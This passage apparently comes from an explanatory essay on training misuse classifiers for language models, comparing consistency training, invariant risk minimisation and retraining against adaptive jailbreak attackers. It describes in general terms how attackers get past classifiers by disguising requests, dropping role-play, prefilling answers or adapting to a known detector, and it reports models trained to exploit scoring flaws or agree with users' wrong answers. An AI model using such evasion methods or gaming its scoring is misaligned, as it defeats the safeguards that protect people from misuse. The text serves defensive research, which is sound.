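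Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this objection on language models they had trained to misbehave. Two of the seven methods they compared match responses or activations across pairs of prompts, as in Irpan and colleagues' work. The other five train a model on its own answers, for example the one it is most confident in. The table shows how often each kind of method reduced the bad behaviour, so 50% means no systematic effect.

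| Behaviour | Training on own answers | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| General misbehaviour learned from bad financial advice | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Relying on a misleading word in reviews | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | 35% | 10% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from one answer to the next and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. The models that exploited scoring flaws did so in many ways, while those that agreed with users followed much the same template each time.

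In the review test, which is the closest to a jailbreak shortcut, the models had learned to treat any mention of "ambiance" as a sign of a positive review. Training the models on their own answers had no systematic effect, which is unsurprising because the word stays in the review and nothing discourages the models from relying on it. The results for the two pair-based methods, with 20 runs each, could be due to chance.

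After consistency training, the models were also more willing to help with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, because other kinds of fine-tuning might also weaken refusals.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the model originally behaved safely. Africa and Mani see no conflict between the two sets of results, because their own models already agreed with users too readily, and even the answers to plain prompts often had this fault. The starting model also mattered in their experiments, where consistency training raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 percentage points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in instruction-trained versions.

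This reply is convincing where someone can check the classifier's verdicts on the plain versions. A developer with labelled prompts can keep only the pairs whose plain version the classifier judges correctly, or give both versions the human label. Neither option works for unlabelled prompts, and one of the method's main advantages is that it can use them.

### Disguises that no rewording covers

Consistency training can miss an attack if it doesn't compare the text that the attack changes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the method on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the assistant's answer. Versions that match activations on the prompt had nothing to correct, because the prompt is the same with and without the attack. Versions that match responses stopped the attacks.

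Training against one problem sometimes helps with another and sometimes makes it worse. Gautam and colleagues found that a model trained only on jailbreak pairs also became less likely to agree with users' mistakes. But training a model to stay calm after repeated rejection made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. They attribute this to the model learning to keep engaging, which is right with a frustrating user but wrong with a dangerous request. They chose their strongest methods for these tests, so typical transfer may be weaker.

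IRM and paired rewordings leave different gaps:

| Cue | IRM | Paired rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play that predicts harm equally well in every source | Keeps it | Discourage it, if some pairs add or remove role-play |
| An unnoticed phrase whose link to harm varies between sources | Can discourage it | Keep it, unless a rewording happens to change it |
| A disguise that appears in no source and no pair | No direct effect | No direct effect |

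Training on paired rewordings is the more practical choice when the developer already knows the disguise, because a program can apply that disguise to thousands of harmful and harmless requests. Neither penalty teaches a classifier to interpret a disguise that it cannot already read, such as the riddle about "winter's breath". A developer can add that riddle to the training pairs, but an attacker can then write a different one.

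## Tests against attackers who adapt, and the case for retraining

IRM keeps the features whose relation to the label was the same in every source the developer had. Its guarantees for new sources, such as Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, assume that this relation will hold there too. Adaptive attackers break this assumption because they write their prompts after the developer has trained the classifier and keep the ones that get through. The next source therefore consists largely of prompts that the classifier misclassifies, however stable its features were across the earlier sources.

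### Harmful intent and its measurement

An attacker who wants instructions for a nerve agent can't drop the harmful intent without giving up the goal, but a misuse classifier doesn't measure intent. It computes a score from words or activations, and the attacker only has to lower that score.

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies people who change their features to get a better decision. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement, which changes the true label as well as the classifier's prediction, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. Their example is a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more has improved. If good engineers merely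 tend to contribute, the extra work is gaming, because it raises the applicant's score but not their skill.

Rewording a harmful request is gaming the classifier, because the request is still harmful. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that standard models of strategic classification assume true outcomes stay the same when people modify their features. That assumption is too strong for job applicants but suits a misuse classifier well. The equivalent of improvement here would be giving up on the harmful request and asking for something harmless.

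In Miller and colleagues' model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where f is the classifier's score and c is the cost of the change. Applicants want a high score and attackers want a low one, so for attackers f gets a minus sign. A cue protects the system only while hiding it costs attackers more than they gain by getting past the classifier.

IRM's penalty measures how much a cue's relation to the label has varied between sources, and it does not include c. The variation can be small because the cue is hard to hide or because nobody has tried to hide it yet, and the training data look the same in both cases.

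How hard a classifier is to fool also affects whether it deters anyone. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a classifier scores applicants only on an effect of skill, but they become more skilled anyway, because changing a cause of skill along with the effect is easier than faking the effect alone. A misuse classifier could similarly reduce harmful requests if disguising them became more trouble than the answers were worth.

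Some disguises confuse the model as well as the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one kind of disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier with the second disguise therefore gets help from a much weaker model. But Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two disguises to mean that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy even less.

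### The worked example with an attacker

In the earlier worked example, IRM kept the stable cue, naming something dangerous. The cue was present in 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones in both sources. Suppose that attackers find wording the classifier doesn't recognise as dangerous, so that it now detects the cue in only 40% of harmful prompts. Benign users write as before. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, accuracy is

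(40% + 75%) / 2 = 57.5%.

The classifier is also overconfident. It still gives a prompt without the cue a 25% chance of being harmful, but in this source the true figure is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 44%. Its average loss rises from 0.562 to 0.755, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by guessing.

Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx penalises the stable cue in sources A and B, so the developer could not have foreseen the problem from any penalty computed on those sources. In the attacked source, the cue's squared slope is about 0.037, five times the penalty on role-play in either training source. But the developer can calculate this only after collecting and labelling the attackers' prompts.

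### Does using fewer cues make evasion cheaper?

Attackers don't have to hide role-play from a classifier that ignores it. To illustrate this concern in the worked example, the table compares a classifier that follows role-play whenever the two cues conflict, as the one from pooled training does, with one that uses only the stable cue and one that flags any prompt containing either cue. The figures assume that the cues are independent among harmful prompts and among benign ones.

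| | Follows role-play | Stable cue only | Either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught if attackers change nothing | 85% | 75% | 96% |
| If they disguise the request | 85% | 40% | 91% |
| If they drop role-play | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| If they do both | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Benign prompts flagged in the training sources | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| Benign prompts flagged on a storytelling site | 90% | 25% | 93% |

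If attackers disguise their requests but keep using role-play, the stable-cue classifier catches less than half as many as the classifier that relies on role-play, which is an argument against using fewer cues. But dropping role-play is often easier than disguising the request. Attackers who drop it get past the role-play classifier every time without changing the request, while the stable-cue classifier catches as many as before. IRM therefore prevents the easier evasion but leaves the classifier vulnerable to disguised requests.

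Flagging either cue catches at least as many attacks as flagging the stable cue alone, whatever the attackers do, but false alarms reach 93% on the storytelling site. An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms would have to raise the threshold and would then miss some of the extra attacks.

How easily attackers can drop role-play depends on the model behind the classifier. Many of them use it because the model refuses the plain request. If the model still refuses, a prompt without role-play gets past the classifier but doesn't get the attacker an answer. Role-play would then be hard to give up, but IRM would discard a cue that had been hindering attackers, because its relation to harm varies between sources. A separate jailbreak detector, whose label is the attack technique, could keep the cue.

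Adding a second measurement of harm may be better than adding a shortcut. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers whose work was not in the training data. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the other classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. An attacker then has to fool two measurements that tend to fail on different prompts. But these were fixed attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage would last against someone trying to beat both.

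### Successful jailbreaks can look less harmful than failed ones

Lowering a prompt's measured harm may also make the model more likely to answer it. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in both plain and disguised forms and had Llama-3.1-8B answer them all. Before the model answered each prompt, a detector used its attention patterns to score the prompt for harmful intent. Llama Guard 3 then judged whether the answer was harmful.

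Disguising the harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. The detector's AUC for telling harmful prompts from benign ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still respectable, but it did worst on the successful attacks, which mattered most. Among the disguised harmful requests, it scored a random successful attack above a random failed one only 22% of the time.

The table shows what this would mean for a filter at two thresholds.

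| Benign prompts flagged | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 42.5% | 14.8% |
| 11.1% | 80.8% | 29.6% |

At the stricter limit on false positives, 23 of the 27 successful attacks got past the filter. It still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same false positive rate, but most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

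The disguise is only part of the explanation, because the few plain requests the model answered also tended to score lower than the ones that failed. Perhaps the model's refusals and the detector depend partly on the same internal signs of harm, so a prompt that hides those signs gets past both. Luo and colleagues offer a slightly different hypothesis, that a disguise weakens the signs the detector uses and separately changes the processes that determine whether the model complies.

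Either explanation would be a problem for a probe trained with IRM. The internal signs of harm could have the same relation to the label in every training source, and so meet IRM's criterion, yet weaken in exactly the prompts that succeed in jailbreaking the model. A developer who tests the probe mostly on jailbreaks that fail might not notice this.

The activations do contain information about which attacks will work. Luo and colleagues trained another classifier on the same measurements to predict which harmful prompts would succeed. Its AUC was 0.930 on the disguised requests, 0.875 on a kind of disguise left out of training, and 0.725 on a more varied set of jailbreaks. But to train such a classifier, a developer needs records of attacks on the model it will protect, and probably new records whenever that model changes.

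The main result depends on only 27 successes and on automated judges. A second judge counted 14 successes, but the detector's AUC for success was again 0.220. The researchers also tested every combination of detectors and answers from three models. Six of the nine results were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above, so the reversal seems real but varies between models. All three exceptions involved answers from Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so disguising them could make little difference.

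### Attackers who know the detector

None of those attacks targeted the detector. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, with attacks that did, on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two older open models. Their simulated attacker had full access to the model and the detector. The researchers set several existing detectors to each flag 5% of benign prompts.

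HiddenDetect, which checks whether a prompt's activations resemble those behind a refusal, caught almost none of the adapted attacks. The share of attacks that produced a harmful answer and escaped detection was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector tracks how close a prompt stays to a set of benign reference prompts from one layer of the model to the next. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks that weren't adapted to evade it, while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. On Vicuna, it caught 85% of attacks that were adapted to evade it. The two detection rates come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adaptation.

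Catching 85% is a big improvement on catching almost none, but that rate may not last. The researchers who built the detector also built the attack on it, and outsiders with more time might build a stronger one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The detector's 5% false positive rate is also a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags.

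These tests did not include IRM, but there is little reason to expect IRM alone to resist this kind of attacker. A linear probe trained with IRM still computes a weighted sum, so an attacker who knows the weights can look for prompts that lower the sum.

### Retraining as attacks change

In the image experiments with V-REx, the program produced new attacks against the current classifier at every training step. But developers of misuse classifiers have to wait for people to invent new jailbreaks, or pay them to, and then update the classifier. Piet and colleagues measured how soon a classifier needs updating. They trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

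The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Weekly retraining on correct human labels also gave 99.7%, so in this test the detector's own free labels worked as well as expensive human ones.

Self-labelling was less reliable in other conditions. The table shows detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

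| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one month of initial data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Whole model, one week of initial data | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Final layer only, one month of initial data | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last two rows, the detector did slightly worse when retrained on its own labels than with no retraining. Those are single runs, so the losses could be chance, but the benefit of human labels is clear. The last row is the closest to a probe, because the language model stays frozen. A developer who uses probes should probably budget for some human labels.

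Sudden changes are much harder to handle. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that were absent from its data. It caught 10% of the successful attacks from one family and 14% from the other. If these attacks appeared in real traffic, the detector would label most of them benign and then learn from those labels. An adaptive attacker could cause this on purpose. The study does not consider this threat.

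Piet and colleagues built a second system to find new attacks by their effect on a model. When a prompt has led to a harmful answer, the system checks whether the same disguise also makes a model answer other harmful requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new families, at a threshold that gave about 1% false positives on the main dataset.

This feature is harder for attackers to avoid than particular wording, because a jailbreak that stops working on other requests is no longer general-purpose. The researchers found it by thinking about what attackers need, not by comparing sources. However, the full check takes too much computation to run on every prompt, starts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and misses jailbreaks that work for a single request.

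Self-labelling depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, and in this dataset they do so partly because of how the researchers built it. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates on one website, according to how popular each template was at the time. People who want to avoid detection have little reason to use a popular template.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed a classifier to cope with sudden changes. They first tested LlamaGuard-8B on 100 plain unsafe prompts, and it caught 72%. When they put the same prompts in three unfamiliar formats, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

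Their own classifier has only 137 million parameters. It labels prompts as safe or unsafe and flags those that look unlike its training data. It learns from each flagged prompt by adjusting a small set of added parameters. In a test with ten jailbreak families, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. It reached its best detection rate on a new family after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

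But every prompt in the new formats was harmful, both in the updates and in the tests. The classifier could therefore score 100% by blocking everything in a format, and if it did, it had learned a new shortcut in two steps. Luo and colleagues' results show how misleading such a test can be. Their detector had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, but 0.50 to 0.52 when they encoded the benign prompts too, because it had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

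Some operators might accept blocking all encoded text, since few ordinary users need it. But one of Yang and colleagues' ten families consists of requests in Zulu, and a classifier that learned to block Zulu would be useless to people who speak it. Each update should therefore include harmless prompts in the new format. IRM needs the same kind of data, so developers can use the same prompts for both.

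### Broad synthetic data and paid attackers

Anthropic tries to cover many attacks in advance and then pays people to find the rest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and put them into known jailbreak styles. Because they do this to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, style should be a poorer guide to the label. To cover a new threat, they can edit the list and generate more data.

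The researchers paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking an early version. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. However, this version refused about 44% of normal traffic to Claude, so it was far too strict to deploy.

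In the best reports, attackers mostly reworded questions until they looked innocent, or drew out long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. None of the successes used well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent explicit. We would expect this if the classifier had learned to recognise harmful content well, since attackers stopped relying on the jailbreak wrapped around the request and disguised the request itself. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their grades implied, so the rewording reduced what attackers gained.

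A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. Together with the model's own refusals, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used disguises not in its training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of normal traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak test data.

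Detection generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of rewording to the training data. They used no invariance penalty, so careful pooled training on broad data can work well without one. Nobody knows whether adding IRM would have raised the 95%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how the system developed after that. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

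| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Normal traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in compute is large, but the final system's improvement in security over the separate classifiers is less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who is attacking. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

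In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This is good evidence that retraining works against a known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier will do against the next one. To find new techniques, Anthropic has launched a programme in which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

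Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks as a precaution. With a wider margin, both disguised harmful requests and legitimate ones have to look more clearly safe to get through. In August, however, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, cutting blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

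Anthropic says in its post on the biology safeguards that legitimate research can be hard to tell from misuse. For example, scientists studying a treatment for a disease sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause it. A researcher and an attacker could therefore send exactly the same prompt. No feature of the text, however stable, can separate them, so the operator needs other information, such as who the user is.

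### Could stable features reduce how often retraining is needed?

Developers can use IRM and still retrain, but a classifier that relied less on short-lived jailbreak styles might need fewer updates. Piet and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They attached harmful requests at random to nearly all of their jailbreak templates over ten months. Because the templates changed over that time while the pool of requests stayed the same, the rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% must come mostly from the templates. A detector that recognised the harmful request equally well inside any template would have kept performing about as well as it did at the start.

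That dataset would not be a fair test of such a detector, though, because it labels jailbreaks rather than harmful requests. A moderation tool flagged the answers to about 1,200 of the ordinary chat queries as toxic, but the researchers found jailbreaks in only 54 of those queries, and the rest count as benign. A classifier that had learned to detect harm would flag many of the rest, and these flags would count as false alarms even where the request was harmful.

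If the miss rate had risen steadily, it would have grown by about 0.6 percentage points a month. An operator who could tolerate 2% would need to retrain after three months, or after six if the rate of increase were halved. People who target the classifier can defeat it much sooner. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, four universal jailbreaks for the separate input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A training method that doubled these times would be valuable, but the developer would still have to watch constantly for new attacks.

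Retraining on successful attacks can also undermine IRM. Suppose the developer in the worked example labels the attackers' prompts and adds them as a third source. The stable cue agrees with the label in 57.5% of these prompts, so its best weight there is ln(0.575 / 0.425) = 0.30, compared with 1.10 in sources A and B. The cue now fails IRM's constraint, as role-play does. If the classifier has no other cues, a strong enough penalty will push it towards scoring every prompt the same.

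Pooled training on the stable cue alone would keep the cue, with a weight of about 0.81 if the three sources are the same size. That is more sensible than discarding it, since the cue is still right more often than not. A developer who adds every successful evasion as a new source and keeps the penalty strong could end up with a classifier that gives its best evidence no weight.

The better response is to retrain the classifier to recognise the attackers' new wording as dangerous. If it again detects the cue in 75% of harmful prompts, the cue is stable in all three sources and there is a reason for IRM to keep it. Retraining requires new examples and usually a model that can learn new features. A linear probe can learn to recognise the new wording only if the language model's activations already represent what that wording means.

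An experiment could show how much IRM helps. Researchers would train one classifier on pooled data and another with IRM, using the same early attack sources and matched benign prompts. They would then freeze both classifiers and compare how many harmful prompts each missed in every later month, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They would also pay two similar groups of testers to break one classifier each, and record how long each group took. IRM might well delay the need for retraining against the later months' prompts, where attackers mostly reuse each other's jailbreaks, but make no difference against the paid testers.
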